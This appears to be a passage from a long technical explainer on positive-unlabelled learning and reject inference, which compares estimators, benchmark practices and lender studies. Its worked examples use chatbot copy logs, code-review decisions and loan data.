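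The model that memorises now scores 0 instead of −0.33. That is still the best possible score, so the formula alone doesn't rule out memorising. To counter this, the training procedure works through the data in small batches. Whenever the estimated loss on negatives falls below zero in a batch, it adjusts the model in the opposite direction to undo some of the overfitting. The new estimate is slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks very quickly as the data grow.

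The method fixed the overfitting on all four datasets in the paper. On three of them, with 1,000 labelled positives and a large pool, it also beat an ordinary classifier trained on the same number of positives and roughly 250 to 560 known negatives. However, it needs the class prior as an input. Kiryo and colleagues tested values up to 20% too high or too low, and the low values did more harm. On one dataset, a value 20% too high gave the best result, probably because the higher value makes the limit at zero apply more often.

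### How the methods compare

Researchers have since proposed many other PU methods, usually with experiments in which the new method performs best. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests 17 of them under the same conditions and identifies two faults in earlier comparisons.

The first concerns how researchers choose settings, such as the learning rate or when to stop training. Many papers chose the settings that scored best on a validation set with true labels, including negatives. Someone with a real PU problem doesn't have these labels, and could train on them if they did. Wang and colleagues recommend two substitutes. Proxy accuracy is 2π times the share of labelled positives that the model gets right, plus the share of the pool that it predicts to be negative. On average, this equals the true accuracy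 plus π, so it ranks models correctly. The other substitute treats the pool as negative and measures how often the model scores a labelled positive above a pool item, which doesn't require knowing the class prior.

On the first of two tasks that used CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, 16 of the 17 methods lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy when their settings were chosen by proxy accuracy instead of true labels. The other, Holistic-PU, fell from 82% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The ranking measure can also mislead, because a model can rank examples well and still set the cutoff between positive and negative in the wrong place. When this measure was used to choose settings for a method called P3MIX-E, the chosen model ranked about 93% of pairs correctly but had an accuracy of 50%, because it labelled every example positive.

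The second fault concerns the pool. In the two-sample setting, the labelled positives and the pool come from separate draws, so the pool has the same mix of classes as the whole population. In the one-sample setting, some positives in a single collection receive labels, and the pool is usually what remains after someone takes those out. A review log is a one-sample case. Removing the labelled positives lowers the share of positives in the pool from π to

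$$\bar\pi=\frac{(1-c)\,\pi}{1-c\,\pi}$$

Removing the 330 accepted changes from the half-reviewed log leaves 670, of which the reviewer would approve 330. This lowers the share of approvable changes from 66% to 49%, but the risk formula still subtracts an amount based on 66%. For the crude rule above, the second term falls from 0.60 to 0.49, which lowers the estimated error rate from 18% to 7%.

Many papers ran two-sample methods on one-sample data in this way, which made those methods look worse than they are and their competitors look better. Wang and colleagues found that the affected methods even became less accurate as the number of labelled positives grew. The correction is to put the labelled positives back into the pool when calculating the pool's loss. This raised accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons on photographs (six methods on four tasks), and both exceptions involved a method called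 Dist-PU.

The table gives percent accuracy on those four tasks, with settings chosen by proxy accuracy. "Unbiased" is the original risk formula, and "non-negative" is the version by Kiryo and colleagues. ImageNette is another collection of photographs. Each collection appears twice because the benchmark split its classes into positive and negative in two ways.

| Task | Unbiased, before correction | Unbiased, after | Non-negative, before correction | Non-negative, after | Best of all methods |
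|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, split 1 | 80.2 | 85.9 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 87.1 (Dist-PU) |
| CIFAR-10, split 2 | 66.2 | 77.2 | 74.3 | 77.7 | 79.1 (PUSB) |
| ImageNette, split 1 | 71.1 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 76.5 | 78.8 (P3MIX-C) |
| ImageNette, split 2 | 60.4 | 72.6 | 69.8 | 74.4 | 76.6 (CVIR) |

A different method comes first on each of the four tasks. After the correction, the non-negative method from 2017 is within 2.3 points of the best method on every task, so most of the apparent progress since then came from how researchers ran the comparisons. For someone with a review log, handling the pool correctly probably matters more than choosing the newest algorithm.

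In the benchmark's one-sample setting, every positive item is equally likely to be labelled. This is a major limitation for such logs, because people rarely click, copy or approve all positive items at the same rate.

### When labels depend on features

Suppose a chatbot gives 500 factual answers and 500 chat answers, such as jokes or advice, and users like 200 of each. The log records only whether users copied an answer, not whether they liked it. People paste facts into documents but rarely copy jokes, so they copy 90 of the factual answers they like and 10 of the chat answers they like.

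| | Factual | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 500 | 500 |
| Liked | 200 | 200 |
| Copied | 90 | 10 |
| Share copied | 18% | 2% |
| Estimated share liked, with constant *c* | 72% | 8% |
| True share liked | 40% | 40% |

Users copied 100 of the 400 answers they liked, so *c* is 0.25. Dividing the copy rates by 0.25 gives 72% for factual answers and 8% for the other kind, although users like both kinds equally. Even with the exact value of *c*, the correction makes a difference in copying habits look like a difference in quality. The two errors cancel in the overall average, which is correct at 40%, so checking the total would not reveal them. The ranking is also no longer reliable, and a reward model trained on copies could learn to favour factual answers even though users like them no better.

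*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) considers labels that are "selected at random", meaning that a positive example's chance of being labelled may depend on its recorded features. This differs from "missing at random": by the usual definition, all positive-unlabelled (PU) labels are missing not at random, because only positives can have them. Ordinary inverse-propensity weighting therefore doesn't work, since no weight can make up for negatives that never receive a label.

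Their solution also uses negative weights. A labelled item with propensity *e* stands for 1/*e* positives, of which 1/*e* − 1 are hidden among the unlabelled items. The method counts the labelled item 1/*e* times as a positive and subtracts 1/*e* − 1 items like it from the negatives. In the example, the propensities are 90/200 = 0.45 for factual answers and 10/200 = 0.05 for chat answers. The 90 copied factual answers stand for 200 liked ones, so 110 liked answers are hidden among the 410 that nobody copied. Subtracting them leaves 300 disliked answers. For chat answers, the 10 copies also stand for 200, and subtracting 190 from 490 again leaves 300. Both estimates are now 40%, which is correct. Lenders use a related reweighting for declined applicants.

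Weights this large make the estimate sensitive to chance. Each copied chat answer counts 20 times, so if users happened to copy 13 instead of 10, the estimated share of liked answers would rise from 40% to 52%. Errors in the propensities also distort the estimate. If the developers believed that users copy 10% of the chat answers they like, when the true figure is 5%, they would estimate that users like only 20% of chat answers.

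A milder kind of bias leaves the ranking intact. The survey by Bekker and Davis describes the "probabilistic gap" assumption, under which the chance of a label rises with the probability that an item is positive. The assumption would hold if users mostly copied the kinds of answers they were most likely to enjoy. It fails in the example, where users like both kinds of answer equally but copy one nine times as often.

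Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, present a statistical test for whether labels depend on features. Given the class prior, the test treats the unlabelled items most similar to the labelled ones as positive. It then repeatedly assigns artificial labels to a random selection of the supposed positives and checks whether the real labels look unusual by comparison.

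The copied answers show why a developer should interpret the result with care. If answer type is the only feature, all 300 supposed hidden positives would be factual, because factual answers have the higher copy rate. The test would compare the real labels, 90% of them on factual answers, with a supposed set of liked answers that is 97.5% factual. It would very likely show, correctly, that the labels are not completely random. But the supposed set contains only 10 chat answers, all of them copied, so users would appear to copy chat answers more readily than factual ones.

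Allowing for labelling bias can also reduce accuracy and slow training when there is no bias. On seven datasets where every positive had the same chance of being labelled, Teisseyre and colleagues compared a method that assumes equal chances with one that estimates propensities. The simpler method was more accurate on four datasets, less accurate on two and equally accurate on one. The method that estimates propensities took 3 to 14 times as long to train.

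### Why the class prior and the propensity are hard to separate

The corrected estimate of 40% used propensities calculated from the number of answers users liked, which the log doesn't record. The log gives only the copy rate for each kind of answer, which is the product of two unknowns, the propensity and the share liked. Copy rates of 18% for factual answers and 2% for chat answers fit the true case, in which users like 40% of both kinds but copy the ones they like at different rates. They fit equally well if users like 72% of factual answers and 8% of chat answers and copy a quarter of the answers they like, or if users like only 18% and 2% and copy every answer they like. As with sightings of a species, more data wouldn't show which explanation is right.

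Assuming a constant *c* still leaves a wide range. In the example, *c* could be anything from 0.18, at which users like every factual answer, to 1, so users could like anywhere from 10% to 56% of all answers.

Training can't find the class prior by itself either. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that a model allowed to choose π along with its predictions can set π to 1 and call everything positive. The risk formula then gives exactly zero. Mansouri and Ben-David put a number on the cost of not knowing the class prior when no available rule is perfect. Without further assumptions, a learner can only guarantee an error rate of

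$$\frac{\max(\pi,\,1-\pi)}{\min(\pi,\,1-\pi)}$$

times that of the best rule, and they prove that no method can guarantee less. If users like 40% of answers, the factor is 1.5. If a reviewer approves 90% of proposals, it is 9, which makes the guarantee almost worthless.

Researchers get around this by assuming more about the data. The strongest common assumption is that positives and negatives never overlap. A weaker one is that some recognisable group of items is entirely positive, such as a kind of change that a reviewer always accepts. The labelled share of that group is then *c*. Chen and colleagues' own method doesn't need an estimate of the class prior, but it too assumes that some items are almost certainly positive. In the copied-answers example, no such group exists. A developer who assumed one would probably pick factual answers, which have the highest copy rate, and conclude that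 users like 100% of them and 11% of chat answers.

If the propensity also varies, the assumptions have to be stronger. Bekker and colleagues require it to depend on only some of the features, such as those the labeller could see. A developer can then divide the data into groups within which the propensity is constant and estimate *c* separately in each. But every group needs its own source of examples that are certain to be positive. In an example from Bekker and Davis (2018), this is plausible because a web page with a "buy" button is commercial whatever tags the labeller saw. For chat answers, it's hard to think of a feature that guarantees the user liked the answer.

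A simpler solution is to label a few randomly chosen examples, which the same paper mentions as a way to estimate the class prior. If the developers asked users to rate 100 randomly chosen answers of each type, and everyone replied, they would typically learn the share of each type that users liked to within about 5 percentage points. Dividing each type's copy rate by this share gives its propensity. The 200 ratings would also include about 120 known negatives, so the developers would no longer be limited to PU learning.

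### When accepted items include mistakes

All of these methods assume that no negative item ever has a label. The 30 faulty changes that the reviewer accepted break this assumption when "positive" means sound. If δ(*x*) is the chance that a negative item with features *x* receives a label by mistake, then

$$\Pr(\text{labelled}\mid x)=e(x)\Pr(\text{positive}\mid x)+\delta(x)\Pr(\text{negative}\mid x)$$

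If *e* and δ are both constant and sound changes are more likely to pass than faulty ones, this does limited damage. The ranking of changes stays correct, and a developer who knows both rates can calculate the probability that a change is sound. But the log contains no information about δ, so the developer has to estimate it another way, for example by testing random samples of the accepted changes and of the pool.

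When developers use propensity weights, each mistaken acceptance counts as 1/*e* positives. The reviewer accepts 530 of the 550 sound routine changes and 100 of the 150 sound risky ones, so the propensities are 0.96 and 0.67. Even with these correct values, the developers would estimate that 93% of routine changes and 45% of risky ones are sound, when the true figures are 92% and 37.5%. The error is larger for risky changes because mistaken acceptances are more common among them and each carries more weight.

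Hidden faults are a worse problem. If a PU classifier can identify changes with hidden faults from their features, it will score them above sound work, as would a reward model trained on every decision. A larger pool will only increase the classifier's confidence in those scores.

The copied answers are even more vulnerable to mistakes because each copied chat answer counts as 20 liked ones. If 5 of the 10 copies came from users quoting a bad answer to complain about it, those five complaints would account for half of the 200 chat answers that the method counts as liked.

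## How lenders infer the outcomes of declined applicants

Lenders often keep the applications they decline, so they know how many they declined and what each applicant put on the form. They also know what they decided, unlike a chatbot developer who sees only which answers users copied. But they don't know whether the declined applicants would have repaid, because those applicants never got a loan. Estimating this is called reject inference.

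Lending Club, a US lending platform, has published records of its loans and rejections. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the records from 2012, which cover 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of the loans, or 16%. The default rate among all applicants could be anything from 2% to 89%, by the same reasoning that put the coding agent's fault rate between 3% and 37%. Of all applicants, 46% had credit scores below 660, and none of them got a loan, so the records contain no comparable borrowers from which to estimate their default rate.

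The features of accepted and declined applicants can also be hard to compare. Lending Club's data shows the full amount requested for a declined application, but for a loan it may show an amount that the credit department reduced. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, count 151 features for the platform's accepted clients and only nine for the rejected ones.

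### What declined applications can add

An early review by Hand and Henley, *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), sorted the methods into three groups. Some extend a model of accepted applicants to the declined ones, some use the distribution of the declined applicants' features, and some bring in supplementary information. Hand and Henley concluded that the distribution of declined applicants' features doesn't help without additional assumptions. For example, a lender who sees that many declined applicants are young learns something about who applies but not whether young people repay.

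*Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) identifies the assumptions behind the common methods. It first describes a case in which a lender can safely ignore declined applicants. The usual credit model is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. If outcomes are missing at random, the model has the right form and there are enough loans, logistic regression on accepted loans alone gives correct probabilities for all applicants. Ignoring declined applicants is therefore also a form of reject inference, and it relies on these assumptions.

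They also show how an extra assumption can make the declined applicants useful. In simulated data, the features of repayers and defaulters each followed a bell-shaped distribution. A model built on this assumption could learn from declined applicants, and it beat logistic regression when the lender declined many people. On real loans, where the assumption held only approximately, the equivalent model did slightly worse than logistic regression at low rejection rates but showed promise at high ones.

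To compare the main methods, suppose a lender sorts 1,000 applicants into three bands by predicted risk. The lender can't know the values in the last column.

| Risk band | Accepted | Accepted who defaulted | Declined | Declined who would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 380 | 19 (5%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Medium | 200 | 30 (15%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |
| High | 30 | 9 (30%) | 270 | 135 (50%) |
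| All | 610 | 58 (9.5%) | 390 | 162 (41.5%) |

The true default rate among all applicants is 22%. Within each band, the declined applicants are riskier than the accepted ones because loan officers noticed things that aren't in the records.

### Giving declined applicants a label

The crudest method is to label every declined applicant a defaulter. This puts the default rate at 44.8%, about twice the true figure, and mislabels 228 people who would have repaid. It also teaches the new model to repeat the lender's old decisions, since any feature that led to rejection now appears to lead to default.

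In hard cut-off labelling, the lender trains a model on accepted loans, uses it to predict each declined applicant's chance of default, and labels those above a chosen threshold as defaulters. With a threshold of 20%, all 270 declined applicants in the high-risk band are labelled defaulters, and the estimated default rate is 32.8%. At 50%, none are, and the estimate is 5.8%.

Ehrhardt and colleagues prove that a common way of inferring outcomes, which assigns each declined applicant the more likely outcome, biases logistic regression even when outcomes are missing at random and data are unlimited. This method treats a 30% chance of default as certain repayment, so the retrained model's predictions end up too close to 0 and 1.

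Parcelling keeps some of the uncertainty. The lender takes the default rate among accepted applicants in each band, multiplies it by a "prudence factor" to allow for declined applicants being riskier, and randomly labels that share of the band's declined applicants as defaulters. With a factor of 1, the estimated default rate in the example is 15.5%. With 1.15, which Ehrhardt and colleagues describe as common in-house practice, it is 17.0%. The correct factors would be 2 in the low-risk band and 1.67 in the others, but a lender can neither estimate these from its own data nor test them. *Driving Financial Inclusion Through Advanced Scoring with Alternative Data* (2025) shows that parcelling is still used, in this case for subprime borrowers.

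One variant, fuzzy augmentation, adds each declined applicant to the data twice, once as a repayer and once as a defaulter, weighted by the model's predicted probability of each outcome. Ehrhardt and colleagues prove that retraining a logistic regression on this data gives back the same model, because the added cases exactly match its predictions.

### Reweighting and Heckman's model

Reweighting, which lenders also call augmentation, is inverse-propensity weighting applied to loans. In the example, the lender accepted a tenth of the high-risk band, so each accepted applicant there counts ten times. The estimated default rate is 15.5%, the same as for parcelling with a factor of 1, because both methods assume that accepted and declined applicants in the same band default equally often. Ehrhardt and colleagues also point out that reweighting can't account for groups that never get loans, such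 as people without jobs.

The economist James Heckman proposed a method in the 1970s for cases where the decision-maker acted on unrecorded information. It uses two equations, one for the decision and one for the outcome:

$$a^*=f(x)+\varepsilon_a,\qquad d^*=g(x)+\varepsilon_d$$

The lender accepts the applicant if *a*\* is above zero, and the borrower defaults if *d*\* is above zero. The two ε terms stand for everything the recorded features leave out. If an officer turns someone down for a good reason that isn't on file, ε for the decision is low and ε for default is high, so the two are correlated. The method estimates this correlation and adjusts the default predictions for it. The version for yes-or-no outcomes is the bivariate probit model.

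With parcelling, the lender has to guess how much the officers knew. Heckman's method is meant to estimate this from data, but it assumes that the ε terms follow a normal distribution and relies on features that affect the decision but are absent from the default equation.

*Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) describes a case where the method can't help. If a lender follows its old scorecard (its scoring model) exactly, the decision has no unexplained part for the method to use. This holds even if the old scorecard used information that the new one lacks, such as court judgments for unpaid debt.

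### Labelling only some of them

Self-learning trains a model on accepted loans, labels the declined applicants about whom the model is most confident, adds them to the training data, and repeats. Early mistakes can spread because later rounds train on them. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, modified the procedure to limit this:

1. An algorithm that detects unusual cases compares the declined applicants with the accepted ones. The lender drops those who differ most, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who are most similar, because they add little.
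2. A simple logistic regression scores a random sample of the rest. Only applicants with the most extreme scores receive labels, and more of them become defaulters than repayers.
3. A more powerful model, built from many decision trees, trains on the enlarged dataset.
4. The process repeats until the estimated performance stops improving.

This still assumes the simple model is right about the extreme cases. If officers declined some safe-looking applicants for good but unrecorded reasons, the procedure could label them as repayers with high confidence.

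### A lender that accepted almost everyone

Testing these methods properly requires outcomes for people a lender would normally decline. One British lender had such outcomes because it occasionally accepted nearly everyone, at its own expense, and recorded which applicants it would usually have turned away. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2019) lists four studies based on the same 12,208 applicants, so this one lender has had a lot of influence on the field.

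The first study, *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003), found only a minimal difference between a model trained on the normally accepted applicants and one trained on all applicants. The lender normally accepted two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those went bad, so the accepted group contained plenty of bad borrowers to learn from.

Banasik and Crook therefore simulated stricter lenders. They built an "old" scorecard from the Scottish applicants, used it to rank the 9,668 English and Welsh applicants, and treated only the top fifth as accepted, then the top two-fifths, and so on. A model trained on the top fifth classified 70.2% of held-out applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for a model trained on everyone. Predicting that everyone would repay would have been right for 66.6%, so the 3.5-point loss is about half of the full model's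 gain over that baseline.

Most of that loss came from putting the cut-off between good and bad applicants in the wrong place. When Banasik and Crook set the cut-off using the true share of repayers among all applicants, the same model got 72.6% right. A lender who knew just that share would gain about two-thirds of the possible improvement, without learning which declined applicants would have repaid.

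Reweighting made Banasik and Crook's models worse. With the top fifth of applicants accepted, it lowered the area under the curve (AUC) from 0.782 to 0.736. The AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their data show why the AUC fell. Among the applicants least likely to be accepted, 37 accepted ones represented 4,641 people, so each counted about 125 times. Of those 37, 84% repaid, compared with only 61% of all the "declined" applicants.

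The bivariate probit model changed the AUC by no more than 0.0002 at any cut-off. Combining it with reweighting lowered the share of correct classifications to 56.8% when only the top fifth were accepted, which is worse than assuming everyone repays.

Ehrhardt and colleagues ran a similar test on three sets of loans from a large French lender, raising the cut-off to create artificial rejections whose outcomes were known. No method of inferring those outcomes was consistently better than ignoring the rejected loans. However, all of these loans had passed the lender's original checks, so they probably resembled the accepted applicants more than real rejections would.

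### Tests on randomly approved loans

Kozodoi and colleagues used data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and employed several of the researchers. The data cover 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 declined ones, and 1,967 that Monedo approved at random, without using its scorecard. At least three months of missed payments were recorded for 39% of the accepted borrowers and 66% of the randomly approved ones.

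They trained models on the accepted and declined applications, then tested them on the random sample with four measures. Besides the AUC, they used a partial AUC that covers only cut-offs at which the lender would accept at most 20% of the bad borrowers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a bad loan and the outcome (1 for a bad loan, 0 for a good one), so lower is better. The bad rate is the share of bad loans among those the model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

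| Method | AUC | Partial AUC | Brier score | Bad rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call all declined applicants bad | 0.668 | 0.638 | 0.235 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 0.640 | 0.212 | 30.2% |
| Ignore declined applicants | 0.798 | 0.692 | 0.182 | 23.9% |
| Hard cut-off labelling | 0.803 | 0.679 | 0.183 | 24.6% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 0.693 | 0.183 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 0.689 | 0.180 | 24.0% |
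| Reweighting | 0.804 | 0.696 | 0.184 | 23.5% |
| Modified self-learning | 0.817 | 0.708 | 0.176 | 22.1% |

Labeling every declined applicant as bad gave the worst result, even though most of those labels were probably right. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random sample is typical, about 73% to 84% of those it declined would have gone bad. The wrong labels still made the model much worse than one trained without any declined applicants.

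Parcelling, reweighting and the two-step Heckman model all had AUCs close to that of a model that ignored the declined applicants. With a sample of 1,967 borrowers, any single AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.01. Comparing methods on the same borrowers is more precise, but differences of 0.005 still don't mean much.

The modified self-learning method was the best on all four measures and would have prevented nearly 2 bad loans in every 100. The gain came from careful selection, since ordinary self-learning had a bad rate of 23.9%, the same as ignoring declined applicants. Of the changes, filtering out the most and least similar applicants helped most. In simulations, the best models used labels for only about 3% to 9% of declined applicants. Labelling all of them made the training data representative, but errors in the labels outweighed the benefit.

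### Better evaluation paid more than better training

Kozodoi and colleagues also studied how well a lender can predict a model's performance before using it. In their simulation, a lender accepted the applicants who looked safest, observed their outcomes, retrained its model and repeated this 500 times. When the lender tested the model on accepted loans, it expected a bad rate of about 0.014, but the actual rate on new applicants was about 0.21, or 15 times as high.

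A remedy called Bayesian evaluation adds declined applicants to the test. An existing scorecard estimates each one's probability of going bad. The lender draws random outcomes from those probabilities, calculates the performance measure on accepted and declined applicants together, and averages the results over many draws. In the simulation, this cut the typical error in the estimated bad rate from 0.20 to 0.09. On the Monedo data, the typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.123 with accepted loans alone to 0.011, and the error in the estimated bad rate fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Reweighting the accepted loans hardly helped.

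This method is somewhat circular because it tests one model with outcomes inferred by another. Ehrhardt and colleagues warn that performance figures based on such outcomes are deceptive. In the invented example, probabilities learned from accepted loans would put the default rate at 15.5%, about halfway between the 9.5% among accepted applicants and the true 22%. So the method can clearly improve an estimate and still leave it far from the true rate. In the simulations, it worked better than testing on accepted loans even when the probabilities were very noisy, but it became less accurate when decisions depended on unrecorded information. Monedo could check the estimates only because it had approved some loans at random.

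Kozodoi and colleagues then estimated the profit from both improvements, assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount due when a borrower defaults. The better training method added $2.97 per loan. Bayesian evaluation added $29.27 when the lender used it to choose what share of applicants to accept. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the gain was at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 per loan. Even at $21, the gain from better evaluation appears to be several times the gain from better training.

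This fits what Banasik and Crook found about the cut-off. A model trained on accepted loans can still rank applicants fairly well, but it underestimates how many will default, and lenders use that estimate to decide how many applicants to accept. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia reach a similar conclusion in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, using a nationally representative sample of US credit records. Ignoring declined applicants significantly affected forecast accuracy but had little effect on how well the scores separated good borrowers from bad.

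Accepted loans can also be a poor guide to which model is best. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas et al., 2019), an earlier study using data from the same kind of random approvals, ranked models with different settings by AUC on accepted loans and again by AUC on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, so choosing a model by its AUC on accepted loans would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

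### When inference helps

Whether self-learning helps depends most on the acceptance rate. In the simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, where 30% of applicants were good, self-learning improved the model only when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of all applicants. The British lender, which accepted two-thirds, had nothing to gain. Self-learning also did better when 2% to 5% of accepted loans went bad, and when good and bad applicants had clearly different features, because it then mislabeled fewer people. These figures aren't firm limits, since Monedo still benefited even though it accepted more than 20% of applicants and 39% of its loans went bad.

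The best method also depends on how often people override the scorecard. In the simulation, Heckman's model did very badly when the lender followed its scorecard closely, but it outperformed self-learning once staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions. Such frequent overrides may be unusual for an automated lender, but would be less so for a code reviewer who reads every change.

Banasik and Crook point out that reweighting works best when a lender has accepted many people who resemble those it declined, and when those people repaid poorly. A lender that declines most applicants most needs a correction, but it has few such borrowers.

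### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods tend to be more selective about whom they label, but few of their tests use true outcomes for declined applicants. Ribeiro and Raimundo's method trains one detector of unusual cases on repayers and another on defaulters. It labels a declined applicant only if that person looks typical of one group and a classifier also predicts the outcome with high confidence. They tested it on data from Lending Club and Home Credit, another lender, without knowing whether any declined applicant would have repaid.

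Ribeiro and Raimundo relied partly on kickout, a measure Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues introduced in 2019. When declined applicants join the pool and the acceptance rate stays the same, some previously accepted borrowers lose their places. A model scores well on kickout if the borrowers who drop out are mostly known defaulters. The measure avoids inventing outcomes for declined applicants, but it doesn't show whether those who are newly accepted would repay. Ribeiro and Raimundo's method did better on kickout than earlier ones, though they found that gains on this measure generally came with somewhat lower AUC.

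*Reject Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, examines whether such methods make lending more or less fair. It also uses Lending Club data, so its measure of fairness is inferred. The researchers plan a follow-up with industry data.

In *AI-BAAM* (2025), a model trained only on approved loans to small Malaysian businesses rated 256 of 264 rejected applicants as high risk and none as low risk. The paper concludes that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But the model's agreement with the lender doesn't show that the rejections were correct, because nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid. If the lender was wrong to distrust certain businesses, it may have approved too few of them for the training data to reveal the error.

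*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines a correction that researchers had applied to 9,780 applications at a German bank, and concludes that the data do not identify what the correction was meant to fix. The paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that when a model is repeatedly retrained using reject inference, its accuracy can rise while it misses more and more of the cases it is supposed to find.

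## When inference fails and random approvals are needed

For the invented lender with three risk bands, reweighting gave an estimated default rate of 15.5%, but the true rate was 22%. The lender's records fit both figures equally well because they contain no outcomes for declined applicants. To choose between the two figures, the lender needs a fact or an assumption from outside its records.

The missing outcomes can determine which of two models is better. *Hidden Tails* gives an example in which outcomes are known for only a quarter of a population, half of them 0 and half 1. One model always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1, so each is wrong in half of the known cases. If every hidden outcome is 0, the model that predicts 0 is wrong about 12.5% of the population and the other about 87.5%, and if every hidden outcome is 1, the error rates are reversed.

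An analyst can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the hidden outcomes differ from the known ones. *Hidden Tails* sets this limit on the odds, which are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For the invented lender, a limit of 2 means the odds of default among declined applicants are between half and twice the odds among accepted applicants in the same band.

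| Assumed limit on the difference in odds | Possible default rate among all applicants |
|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 15.5% |
| 2 | 11.4% to 21.1% |
| 3 | 9.8% to 24.7% |
| No limit | 5.8% to 44.8% |

The true odds are 1.9 to 2.3 times as high among the declined applicants, so a limit of 2 gives a range that just misses the true rate. The lender could not tell from the log that 2 is too low.

Developers of fraud filters have the same problem with blocked payments. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter partly on blocked payments, using newer fraud models' scores in place of the unknown outcomes. The new filter was more precise than the one already in use. But the paper warns that the method may pass on the old filter's bias if the original block relied on something the newer models don't observe. It also advises against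 treating the inferred results as true labels.

### Shadow variables

One outside assumption that can, in principle, give an exact answer is that a recorded feature is a shadow variable. A shadow variable predicts the outcome (relevance) but does not affect selection once the outcome and the other features are known (exclusion).

For example, the reviewer accepted 120 of the coding agent's 400 risky changes, and 20 of those 120 were faulty. Suppose the log also records how long the agent took to write each change, and the reviewer never sees this time. Slow changes are more often faulty, but the reviewer is just as likely to accept a slow sound change as a quick sound one, and just as likely to accept a slow faulty change as a quick faulty one.

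| | Proposed | Accepted and sound | Accepted and faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 205 | 70 | 8 |
| Slow | 195 | 30 | 12 |

Let each accepted sound change stand for *a* sound changes, and each accepted faulty change for *b* faulty ones. By the exclusion condition, *a* and *b* are the same in both rows, so

$$70a+8b=205,\qquad 30a+12b=195$$

The solution is *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 12.5. This correctly gives 150 sound changes and 250 faulty ones, even though no one recorded the faults the reviewer was reacting to.

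If writing time had nothing to do with quality, both rows would have the same ratio of sound to faulty changes, and the two equations would be equivalent. A weak relationship is nearly as bad. Suppose 203 changes were quick, of which the reviewer accepted 52 sound and 10 faulty ones, and 197 were slow, of which the reviewer accepted 48 sound and 10 faulty ones. The equations still give the right answer, but if the reviewer had accepted one more faulty quick change, *b* would be −62.5, which implies a negative number of faulty changes.

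Exclusion is harder to check. If slow changes tend to be long and the reviewer dislikes long changes, the equations will give a wrong answer that may look reasonable.

### The German bank

In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Michael Bücker returns to a 2013 study he co-wrote about a German bank that had received 9,780 loan applications and accepted 4,000. Of the accepted borrowers, 169 defaulted. The study used the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address as its shadow variable, because this seemed to have the least effect on acceptance. The study did not check whether this feature predicted repayment, and it hardly does. It scores 0.33 on a measure of relevance where statisticians usually look for at least 10.

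The original estimate was that, among people with the same recorded features, the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for a good risk as for a bad one. The 95% set that Bücker now calculates runs from about 1.6 to 630,000. A value of 1.6 would mean the bank's staff could barely tell good risks from bad ones beyond what was on file, while 630,000 would mean they almost never got it wrong. At the 99% level, the set has no lower limit. Even the 95% set may be too narrow, because Bücker has not established that sets calculated this way contain the true value 95% of the time.

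The bank had also accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so a few accepted new customers have to represent many declined ones. With the weights from the 2013 model, the 4,000 accepted loans have an effective sample size of 154.

No other feature would have worked better. Of the 13 the bank recorded, four passed a test for exclusion, but none of those four predicted repayment well. The credit-bureau score did, but it was also the third-strongest influence on acceptance. Bücker then checked Lending Club's data for 2014, which cover 1.84 million applications and 223,102 loans. All six features he examined affected acceptance. The credit score was again the best predictor of repayment, but it explained the platform's decisions about five times as well as it explained repayment.

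Bücker proves that we should expect this. Suppose a lender accepts people according to a score that predicts default as accurately as possible from the recorded features. A feature can affect acceptance only through the score, so exclusion holds only for features that the score ignores. But the best possible score ignores only features that would not improve its predictions, so any feature that satisfies exclusion is useless as a shadow variable.

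There are exceptions, since "no predictive value" means none in a form that the score can use. For example, a simple scorecard might add a fixed number of points for each year of age. If the youngest and oldest borrowers both default more often than the rest, the scorecard could fail to capture that pattern, which could then serve as a shadow variable. The score must not capture any of the pattern, though. In Bücker's simulations, a feature that the score could partly use was no better as a shadow variable than one it could fully use. Lenders might also find a shadow variable if they want to predict something other than what the score was built to predict, such as repayment over a longer period.

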